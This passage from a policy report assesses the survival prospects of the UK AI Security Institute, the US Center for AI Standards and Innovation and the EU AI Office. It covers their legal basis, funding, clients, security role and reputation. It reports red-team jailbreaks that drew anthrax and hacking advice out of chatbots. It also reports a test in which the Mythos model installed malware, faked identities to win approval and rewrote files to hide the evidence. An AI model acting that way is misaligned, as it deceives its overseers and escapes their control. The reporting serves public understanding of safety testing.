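The closure of the Bureau of Mines suggests that doing security work protects an agency less once the threat seems to have passed. The threat from AI now seems very urgent. In October 2026 governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used for much of the web. In November Burnham said that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. While such incidents continue, closing an agency that studies AI-enabled attacks would be hard to defend, but merging it into a larger security agency might not be.

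### Reputation: strong among specialists, untested with the opposition

The institute's reputation rests mainly on finding problems that others have missed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, describes its staff asking a chatbot for help with making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave them instructions after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. In another test, they took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. At the time of the report, the institute had roughly 100 employees and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

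During a test, the Mythos model tried to install malicious software and invent identities to persuade people to approve its actions, although nobody had specifically told it to. It then rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye. The institute often removes safeguards that public versions have, so its tests can show what a model is capable of without showing how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

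Developers take the institute's results seriously enough to publish them. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several weaknesses the institute had found. The institute was also the only government body outside the United States to get early access to Mythos in April 2026, and security experts widely cited its findings, according to the New York Times report.

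This evidence calls for caution because a developer can choose which weaknesses to publish, and it gains credibility by showing that a government tested its model. The institute also needs the goodwill of the companies it tests, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. There is no sign that it has softened its findings, but outsiders would have trouble telling because its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

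The institute scores a 2 for the respect it has from specialists. Support from both main parties could justify a 3: Sunak founded the institute and still defends it, and two Labour prime ministers have kept and funded it. Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But he no longer leads the Conservatives, and he was defending his own creation.

The views of the parties that might form the next government matter more, but they are mostly unknown. Neither the current Conservative leadership nor Reform UK, which is further to the right, appears to have said publicly whether it would keep the institute. Clear commitments from the other opposition parties are also hard to find.

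In October, Narayan said that some people further to the left want Britain not to build AI at all, while some further to the right would let "tech barons" do as they like, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. He was a minister describing his opponents, and he was talking about AI in general, but both attitudes could threaten the institute. A government that wanted fewer restraints on AI companies might cut the institute's testing, and one that wanted more might replace voluntary testing with a regulator.

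The next general election must take place by mid-August 2029, because a parliament can last at most five years from its first meeting and this one first met in July 2024. The prime minister can call it earlier. The 2025 review's day-to-day funding runs out in March 2029, so the institute's funding could already be up for renewal when a new government takes office, unless ministers have settled it by then.

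A change of prime minister without an election is also a danger to the institute. Burnham is the country's seventh prime minister in just over a decade (Bir, 2026, *New UK leader Burnham unveils Cabinet*). The institute has worked under three of them in about three years, and only one of the two changes between them followed a general election.

### New ministers have changed the institute without closing it

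Labour kept the institute in 2024, and the institute has grown since, even though it looks like a good candidate for closure. James and colleagues found that ministers like to close their predecessors' agencies, and a Conservative prime minister founded this one. Ministers also have complete control over it, and it is often in the news.

New ministers did want to rearrange what they had inherited, as James and colleagues describe, but their changes left the institute in place. Kyle announced a "revitalised" institute under a new name while promising that its work would stay the same, which let him put his mark on it with little disruption. Burnham went further on his first day. He abolished the department, gave the AI minister a seat at Cabinet and created his own AI taskforce.

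The institute's three-year record is too short to count as evidence against the finding. At Greasley and Hanretty's average hazard of 7.4% a year, an agency has a 79% chance (0.926³) of lasting three years. If changes of minister doubled the hazard to 14.8%, the chance would still be 62%, so the institute's survival is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

The reorganisation could also harm the institute in ways that termination studies do not record. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time. Many of the institute's specialists took a pay cut to join, so they could easily find better-paid work elsewhere.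 Losing 20 of them would hurt a body of this size far more than moving to another department.

Prime Minister Burnham's support gives the institute a powerful protector while he is in office, but it could also make the institute look like his project to whoever follows him. Burnham wants AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he has asked the institute to publish details of new international standards for the group to discuss. He is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

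### Could the new security bodies take over its work?

The October 2026 Budget funded several new bodies whose subjects overlap with the institute's. The largest is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, while the institute examines whether an AI model could help someone create one. The work differs but requires some of the same rare experts, so the lab is more likely to compete for the institute's staff than for its role. The government had published few details about the lab by the time of the Budget, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

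The National Agentic Security Unit comes closer to the institute's own work. It gets £40 million to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, go "rogue", according to Professional Security (2026). The institute studies the same behaviour before a model is released. The two roles are complementary in principle, but investigating real incidents would soon teach the unit a lot about how models fail, and ministers may pay more attention to a unit that deals with emergencies. If money became tight, the Treasury could reasonably question whether the government needs both.

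The National Cyber Security Centre is also getting £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems. That work protects networks and does not test AI models, but if the government merged all its AI and cyber experts, it would probably build the merged body around the National Cyber Security Centre because it is larger and older. Burnham's AI taskforce competes in a different way, because it will lead on strategy and could become the prime minister's main source of advice on AI.

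None of this was happening by the end of 2026. The institute's £120 million was more than the government's contribution to any of these new bodies, and Burnham was giving the institute more to do. A takeover would become more plausible after a serious incident the institute had failed to foresee, or after a spending review in which departments were asked to remove overlaps. A merger would count as the institute's end even if all its testing continued.

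### The score

The institute's equal total is 8 out of 15 (53%). Its weighted total is 7 out of 16.5 (42%), because the missing statute counts double and the secure budget counts half. Two of the ratings are doubtful. Someone who thinks one request from a trade association is too little for a 2 in clientele would take a point off both totals, and someone who accepts Sunak's support as proof of respect across parties would add a point to both. A law requiring the institute to exist would raise the equal total to 11 (73%) and the weighted total to 13 (79%).

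| Predictor | Score | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | 0 | It is a unit inside a ministry, and the prime minister moved it without a vote in Parliament | High |
| Budget | 2 | It has £240 million from a multi-year review and another £120 million over an unstated period | High for the rating, low for the annual amount |
| Clientele | 2 | TechUK asked for more funding, and companies and officials use its tests, but nobody legally needs them | Medium to low |
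| Security mission | 2 | It works jointly with cyber, defence and policing bodies, but has no legal security duty | High |
| Reputation | 2 | Developers publish its findings and specialists cite them, but the main opposition parties' views are unknown | Medium |
| Equal total | 8 out of 15 | | Likely range 7 to 9 |
| Weighted total | 7 out of 16.5 | | Likely range 6 to 8 |

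## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In 2023 the Biden administration secured a voluntary agreement from the companies building the most advanced AI models to let the government test new models before release. The government needed an office to design and run the tests. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit.

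The new office was small and had little money. Reich (2025) recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress had neither authorised nor funded it, so the Commerce Department paid for it with leftover money in its own budget. Reich, a political philosopher on loan from Stanford University, worked there from April 2024 to January 2025 at no cost to the government.

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The Commerce Department had set up the institute by its own decision, so the repeal did not close it. Reich suggests two other reasons for its survival. The institute mostly tested whether models could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, which worry both parties. The companies also benefited, because they could tell the public that someone else had checked their work. In March 2025 he mainly feared that the administration,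 which was dismissing recently hired staff across the government, could gut the new office by accident.

In May 2025 the administration planned to rename the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The next month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name without the word "safety".

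### Sidelined in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

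The ban on publishing had at least one exception. On 17 July NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable model of its kind, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. The administration may have allowed reports on Chinese models while blocking those on American ones, but one report isn't enough to show this. If so, outsiders would have reason to wonder which findings had been withheld.

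In the summer of 2026, Transformer argued that the centre had been sidelined but was not under threat. It mainly cited the government's response to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but its results had little influence. The outcome depended much more on advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had Trump's attention.

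There is good evidence that nobody was trying to close the centre. No senior official appears to have proposed abolishing it, and it was still testing models. A House committee had just voted unanimously to give it a statutory basis, and the White House science adviser supported doing so.

The centre's position worsened after Transformer made this judgement. According to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press, the White House informally asked the centre's staff to report to one of its offices. The reported plan to move three senior officials there would bring the centre even closer to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry.

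Being sidelined also threatens the centre's survival. Weak support from the administration counted against the Bureau of Mines in 1995. If officials and companies get used to making decisions without the centre, fewer of them will object when someone proposes moving its staff to another body. Transformer was probably right that abolition was unlikely in the near future, but its judgement is weaker evidence about the chance of a merger.

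### Has the centre already ended once?

The centre survived June 2025 under Lewis's three-part test. Its name changed, but it stayed in NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers at the time. Its functions changed only partly. It gained the jobs of assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulations that the government considers burdensome, but it kept testing models for dangerous capabilities. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described this as the same core mission under a new name.

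The centre is harder to classify under the wider rule used by Greasley and Hanretty. Lutnick's department criticised the previous administration's work and presented the centre as a break with it, which gave outsiders a reason to reconsider what they believed about the centre. But companies dealt with many of the same people under the same voluntary system. The centre is best counted as a survivor, though the case for counting it as ended is stronger than it was for the British renaming.

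In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This renaming matters much less because it followed from the government-wide order on vocabulary. NIST's general page on its AI work, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by 30 September, a day after the order.

A move to the White House would be more serious. Under Lewis's rule, the centre would survive if it went on testing models for the same dangers. If its staff became policy advisers and stopped testing, its name, location and functions would all have changed since 2024, and the centre would have ended under his rule. Greasley and Hanretty would record an ending as soon as a larger body absorbed the centre, even if the tests continued.

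### Founding instrument: several bills but no statute

The centre scores 0 because its existence still depends on decisions by the Commerce Department. The main attempt to change this is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California. It would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring its old initials.

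The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal year 2027 to 2032 and limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should have more powers and whether it should leave NIST, so a law meant to protect the centre could lead to its relocation. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, according to Transformer, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety testing.

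The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

The Senate has a broader bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced it on 26 February 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The bill would write the centre into law, have NIST develop ways to attack and defend AI systems in tests, and set up prize competitions for AI research. An earlier version passed the Senate commerce committee by voice vote in 2024 but never became law. The new version appears to have made no progress since it was introduced.

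Supporters could also try to write the centre into law through the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. The House had passed its version by November, but the Senate's had stalled. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50–46 in July. By December the public argument about AI in the bill was mainly about exports of advanced chips to China, and there was no clear sign of a provision to codify the centre.

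Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Codification has support in the White House. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, told a House hearing early in 2026 that codifying the centre was important to the administration's AI agenda, MeriTalk reported. He also said the centre should focus on standards, so he might not support a bill that gave it power over companies.

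### Budget: a small sum that Congress renews each year

The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This seems to contradict Reich, who said that Congress never funded it. Congress probably let NIST spend part of its research money on the centre without giving the centre its own account, which fits Roll Call's report that Congress provided "up to" $10 million for 2026.

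The centre scores 1 for a named yearly sum, but this is a weak 1 because the sum is described as "up to" an amount. If NIST could spend the money elsewhere, a strict scorer might give the centre 0.

Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan supports the centre's work only temporarily.

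Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million a year, five times what his own bill would authorise. He proposed that figure in committee and then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him. According to Transformer, the bill would authorise less because House rules stopped it from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

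Authorising even $100 million would leave the score at 1, because an authorisation allows Congress to spend money later but doesn't provide any. The centre would still depend on a separate spending decision each year, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with a summary that expresses general support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies, alongside quantum computing and weather research. The summary doesn't mention the centre. NIST could spend money for AI research on its other laboratories, so this support doesn't guarantee the centre any funding.

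Kratsios told Congress that the centre could use more resources because people who can test advanced models earn far more at private companies. The centre's budget is so small that a few resignations could stop a line of testing.

### Clientele: companies asked Congress to keep it

In December 2024, after Trump's election, industry groups urged Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Their members included Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Their appeal is stronger evidence than a routine request for money because they made it when the institute was in danger. By August 2026 OpenAI was also asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre therefore scores 2.

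The centre also has users inside the government. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Bloomberg Government that NIST's AI work served every part of government and might be an efficient way to provide technical help. According to NIST, the centre has since agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems before purchase. An agency that relies on those evaluations would lose practical help if the centre closed.

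However, no company needs the centre's approval to release a model, and companies may soon have another way to show that outsiders have checked their work. The largest AI companies promised to hire external auditors in a voluntary accord they signed with Trump in September 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report on a December meeting with the government, they planned to do so by the end of the year. They also wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to check whether they were keeping their promises.

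Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances. He is probably right about the most sensitive tests. But a private auditor may be good enough for a company that mainly wants an outside opinion to show customers.

### Security mission: a formal task with little public evidence

The centre scores 2 for its security mission. According to NIST, its official tasks include working on evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems that a hostile government could exploit.

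Much of the public evidence for the American centre's joint work is a list of things it is supposed to do, so it is less clear how much takes place than it is for the British institute, which has named partners and a record of shared projects. Someone who wanted proof of regular joint testing could give the American centre a 1.

Security work may have helped the centre survive the change of president, as Reich suggests, but it has not guaranteed the centre influence. The arguments over Mythos were largely about security, yet the government relied more on other people than on the centre.

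### Reputation: support in Congress, less trust in the White House

When the Commerce Department announced the new centre in 2025, it said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). This amounts to a charge that the work had been political. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, had written after the 2024 election that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or an excuse for technology companies to censor people. Ted Cruz, a Republican who was about to chair the Senate commerce committee, strongly opposed Biden's AI order.

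Support in Congress since then has come from both parties, which is hard to reconcile with a purely partisan reputation. Republicans and Democrats voted together for H.R. 9363, and two senators from each party sponsored the Senate bill. Obernolte says the centre did many of the same things under both administrations. He argues that it is unhealthy for each new president to create a new agency for the same purpose.

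Specialists also respect the centre. Transformer reported that the centre's technical staff is widely considered among the best in Washington. It includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making language models behave as intended. However, companies have mentioned the British institute more often in their published accounts of weaknesses, and specialists can't judge American findings that the government won't release.

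The centre scores 2. Cross-party support in Congress could justify a 3, but the White House removed the centre's director, stopped most of its reports and ignored much of its advice. An agency's reputation with the president's circle mattered a great deal in the closures and layoffs of 2025. Some votes to put the centre into law may also reflect support for government testing in general more than respect for the centre itself.

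### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and will hold 56 Senate seats to 44. From January 2027 the United States will have divided government, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress.

When the institute began in November 2023, Biden was president, Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate. Party control was the same in 2024, so the terms for party change and unified government in Lewis's model, which is a rough guide here, were all zero.

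By 2026 a president from the other party was in office, which adds 0.52 to the log hazard in Lewis's first model. Republicans also controlled both houses of Congress, which adds 0.67 for unified government. The total is 1.19, and e^1.19 is about 3.3, so the centre's hazard rate in 2026 was roughly 3.3 times its 2024 level.

In 2027 the total falls from 1.19 to 0.78. It loses the 0.67 for unified government and gains 0.26 because the new House majority differs from the one in 2023. The hazard rate is therefore e^(0.78 − 1.19), or about 0.66, times the 2026 rate. If Congress codified the centre, and codification worked as well as creation by statute, the rate would be multiplied by another 0.48.

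The last column of the table assumes, purely as an example, that the centre had a 3% chance of ending in 2024.

| Situation | Terms | Sum | Hazard compared with 2024 | Yearly risk in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 2026 | President 0.52, unified government 0.67 | 1.19 | 3.3 | 9.9% |
| 2027, no statute | President 0.52, House 0.26 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 6.5% |
| 2027, with a statute | President 0.52, House 0.26, statute −0.73 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 3.2% |

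On these figures, codification would almost cancel the extra risk from the change of president.

The new Democratic House counts as unfriendly in the model only because Republicans held the House when the institute opened. This way of identifying opponents is misleading here because a Democratic administration created the institute without asking Congress, though it is sensible for most agencies. Without the House term, the hazard rate in 2027 falls to about half its 2026 level instead of two-thirds. Lewis's second model, which adds the term for a complete change of party control, also gives about half, although the increase between 2024 and 2026 is 2.6 times instead of 3.3.

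Two of Lewis's other terms would raise the figures for both 2026 and 2027. His first model adds 0.38 for any Republican president, which would make the 2026 hazard about 4.8 times the 2024 level. It also adds 0.96 in wartime, but it is unclear whether the American military action involving Iran would count as a war under his definition. If either term applies in both years, it doesn't change the comparison between them.

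A bigger problem is that Lewis's sample left out offices this small, which a department can empty of staff without openly deciding to close them. The model also assumes that opponents in Congress can restrain a president, but the dismantling of USAID showed that this restraint has weakened. The elections have probably reduced the danger, but the 0.66 is not a forecast.

### What the new Congress has said

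Democrats have promised many investigations of AI companies, data centres and chip sales to China. Their plans for AI legislation are less settled. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their powers. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

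Members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. It plans to help write AI bills, investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond to them. More than two dozen members had joined by December, and they are natural allies for the centre because they will need technical advice.

Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has also asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to stop the release of AI models that could cause a catastrophe. Congress would need a body with technical experts to make this power work, and the centre is an obvious candidate, though not the only one.

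Republicans who voted for the centre in June might vote against codifying it if Democrats make codification part of a more ambitious AI bill. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the AI bill she wrote with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

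Democrats would also need Republican support to pass a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats, and Trump would have to sign the bill. A narrow bill like H.R. 9363 is more likely to meet those conditions than a broad one.

### The Super Intelligence Force and other rivals

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton had held that post only since August and had previously chaired the financial markets regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

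The other leaders Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None is from the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Wiles had already been involved in the arguments over Anthropic's models.

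The Force's first task is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's proper role. It has 120 days, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. The Force will also review how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to improve the government's response under existing law. It will talk to consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

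The Force coordinates policy rather than testing models, so it does not directly replace the centre. It could even help the centre, because its senior officials have to assess AI risks and need technical evidence, which the centre already has staff to produce. If Clayton came to rely on those staff, the centre would gain the powerful defender it lacked in the arguments over Mythos.

The Force is a more serious rival for the centre's role as the companies' main contact in government. NIST gives the centre that job, but in December the companies and the Force discussed the next steps under the companies' accord. If the companies can deal directly with people who report to the president, they have less reason to give time and access to a small office in NIST. Clayton's report could also recommend putting AI testing under the intelligence agencies. That would raise the centre's security rating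 to 3, but the centre might stop being a separate body.

Some in Congress want to give the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government systems. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations.

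Gottheimer's bill would make reviews of AI models compulsory, which would be much stronger than the current system. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to models and ruled out compulsory licensing. The centre was reportedly going to have an important part in that framework. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations but the NSA would do the reviews, so the centre could lose its most important work just as that work became compulsory. It might then concentrate on voluntary standards and on tests that don't require secret information. The bill had only reached committee, and Congress may never vote on it because there are many competing AI proposals.

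### The score

The centre's equal total is 7 out of 15 (47%), and its weighted total is 6.5 out of 16.5 (39%). The 2025 closures showed why the equal total is the safer guide for an American body under this president. A statute that required the centre to exist would raise the equal total to 10 (67%) and the weighted total to 12.5 (76%). If the statute only described the centre's tasks and left its future to the commerce secretary, the totals would be 9 (60%) and 10.5 (64%).

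| Predictor | Score | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | 0 | The Commerce Department created it, and no codification bill is known to have passed either house | High |
| Budget | 1 | Congress provides up to $10 million a year, and a larger authorisation would still need yearly funding | Medium |
| Clientele | 2 | Industry groups asked Congress to keep it when it was in danger, but no company legally needs it | High |
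| Security mission | 2 | It has formal tasks with defence and intelligence agencies, though little of the joint work is public | Medium |
| Reputation | 2 | Specialists and members of both parties support it, but the White House has restricted and bypassed it | Medium to low |
| Equal total | 7 out of 15 | | Likely range 6 to 8 |
| Weighted total | 6.5 out of 16.5 | | Likely range 5.5 to 7.5 |

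## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the only one of the five bodies that enforces a law, the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had full enforcement powers over companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. It can demand technical documents, test the models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

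These powers make the Office look better protected than a research institute, but they legally belong to the European Commission, which can reorganise the Office much more easily than it can change the law.

### Founding instrument: a Commission department named in a law

The European Commission created the Office without a vote in Parliament. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* made the Office part of the directorate-general for digital policy and subject to that department's annual plan.

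The AI Act, which followed a few months later, names the Office many times but doesn't make it a separate body. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* shows. Article 64 itself requires the Commission to develop expertise in AI "through the AI Office" and member states to help with the Office's tasks.

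The Commission can therefore reorganise the Office on its own, but changing the powers requires a new law. The Commission would have to propose that law, and both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would have to agree.

| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Rename the Office, replace its head or move it to another directorate-general | The Commission |
| Split it up, or merge it with the teams that enforce other digital laws | The Commission |
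| Repeal the 2024 decision and give the work to an ordinary unit | Probably the Commission, but the AI Act makes this awkward |
| Give the Commission's enforcement powers to national authorities | The Parliament and the Council |
| Replace the Office with a separate EU agency | The Parliament and the Council |

It is unclear whether the Commission could repeal the 2024 decision. Article 64 seems to require that something called the AI Office exist, and the Act's definition of the Office refers to the decision by date. However, if the Office is only a function, the Commission could probably satisfy Article 64 by giving the name to any team. The Commission's enforcement powers would continue in either case. Revising the decision would be simpler, and its preamble allows this once the Act is in place.

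The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has much stronger legal protection than the AI Office. The Parliament and the Council established it through a dedicated regulation. It has a separate legal identity, a management board and income from fees. The Commission can't abolish it or absorb it into a department. In 2026, both the Parliament and the Council had to approve even a technical correction to its founding regulation.

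The Office scores 2 because a statute names it but the executive largely controls whether it continues as a distinct organisation. Someone who thinks Article 64 requires the Office to exist could give it a 3. A stricter scorer could give it a 1, by analogy with the National Biological Service, whose tasks legally belonged to the Interior Secretary. But no law authorised that service itself, whereas the AI Act names the Office and directs the Commission to work through it.

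In Lewis's data, the Office would count as an agency created without a statute, because the Commission's decision came before the Act. That would be a little misleading, since the Parliament and the Council had already reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and the Commission set up the Office early so that it could prepare. The Office had legislative support from the start, unlike USAID, which waited 37 years for a statute.

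### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to make it simpler to apply. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the Act's rules but gave the Office more to enforce.

The main addition is supervision of certain AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. The Office is now the only authority that supervises a system built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. For example, it would supervise Google's own chatbot, while a national authority would normally supervise another company's product built on Google's model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

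For these systems, the Office can now inspect company premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can make a company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

The Omnibus also limited the Office in several ways:

- **Exceptions.** National authorities keep responsibility for some systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts.
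- **Procedure.** The Office must tell national authorities before it restricts or withdraws a system in their country. It needs a judge's permission for an inspection where national law requires one.
- **Information.** A company doesn't have to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, although the Office can fine it for a false answer. To compel an answer, the Office must issue a formal decision. Member governments added this distinction during the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.
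- **Delay.** Most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will start in August 2028.

A smaller change concerned the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out new AI systems. The Commission originally proposed that the Office would set one up from 2028, according to a summary on IPEX. Under the final law, the Office "may" set one up but does not have to.

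On balance the Office gained from the Omnibus. This is encouraging for its survival, because politicians who wanted to reduce the burden of AI regulation still chose to expand the regulator. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Members were voting on a large package, though, so the result doesn't measure support for the Office.

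The Omnibus did not change the Act's definition of the Office, so the new powers still belong to the Commission and would survive if the Commission moved the Office's staff to another department.

### Budget: money from programmes the Office does not control

The Office has no budget of its own. Under the 2024 decision, its permanent officials come from the directorate-general's existing staff. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for the Office's temporary and contract staff with money moved from the programme's administrative budget. The part of the programme reserved for AI pays for the Office's other work.

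This money has some stability because the EU sets its main spending limits for seven years at a time. But the programme ends in 2027, and in July 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it and several other programmes with a European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. The Office would then have to compete for money within a much larger fund whose main purpose is to support European industry. Member governments must agree unanimously on the long-term budget, and the Parliament must consent to it.

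To protect the Office's funding, the Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 under which the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement. Under the preamble, published on EUR-Lex, these should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither text gives a number, and both leave the final decision to the normal budget process. The Parliament could cite the new paragraph to criticise a cut, but it would be hard to prove in court that a particular sum was inadequate.

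The Office can also recover some costs. If a company breaks the rules for AI systems the Office supervises, the Office can charge it the full cost of the investigation, including staff time. Providers of certain high-risk systems will pay for the tests they need before they can sell their products. These payments won't be a dependable income for the Office, because investigation charges depend on finding violations and much of the testing money will go directly to private testing bodies. Fines under the new rules for AI systems go into the EU's general budget.

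The budgets have been modest. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office's €46.5 million budget with £100 million for the British institute. Both figures are old, and a current official headcount for the Office is hard to find.

The Office scores 1, though no level on the scale fits well. Its host funds its officials from general resources, which would earn a 0, but a multi-year programme funds its operations, which would earn a 2. A separate, named allocation for the Office in the 2028 budget would justify raising the score to 2.

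### Clientele: companies must deal with the Office, but few need it

AI companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU can't avoid the Office. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

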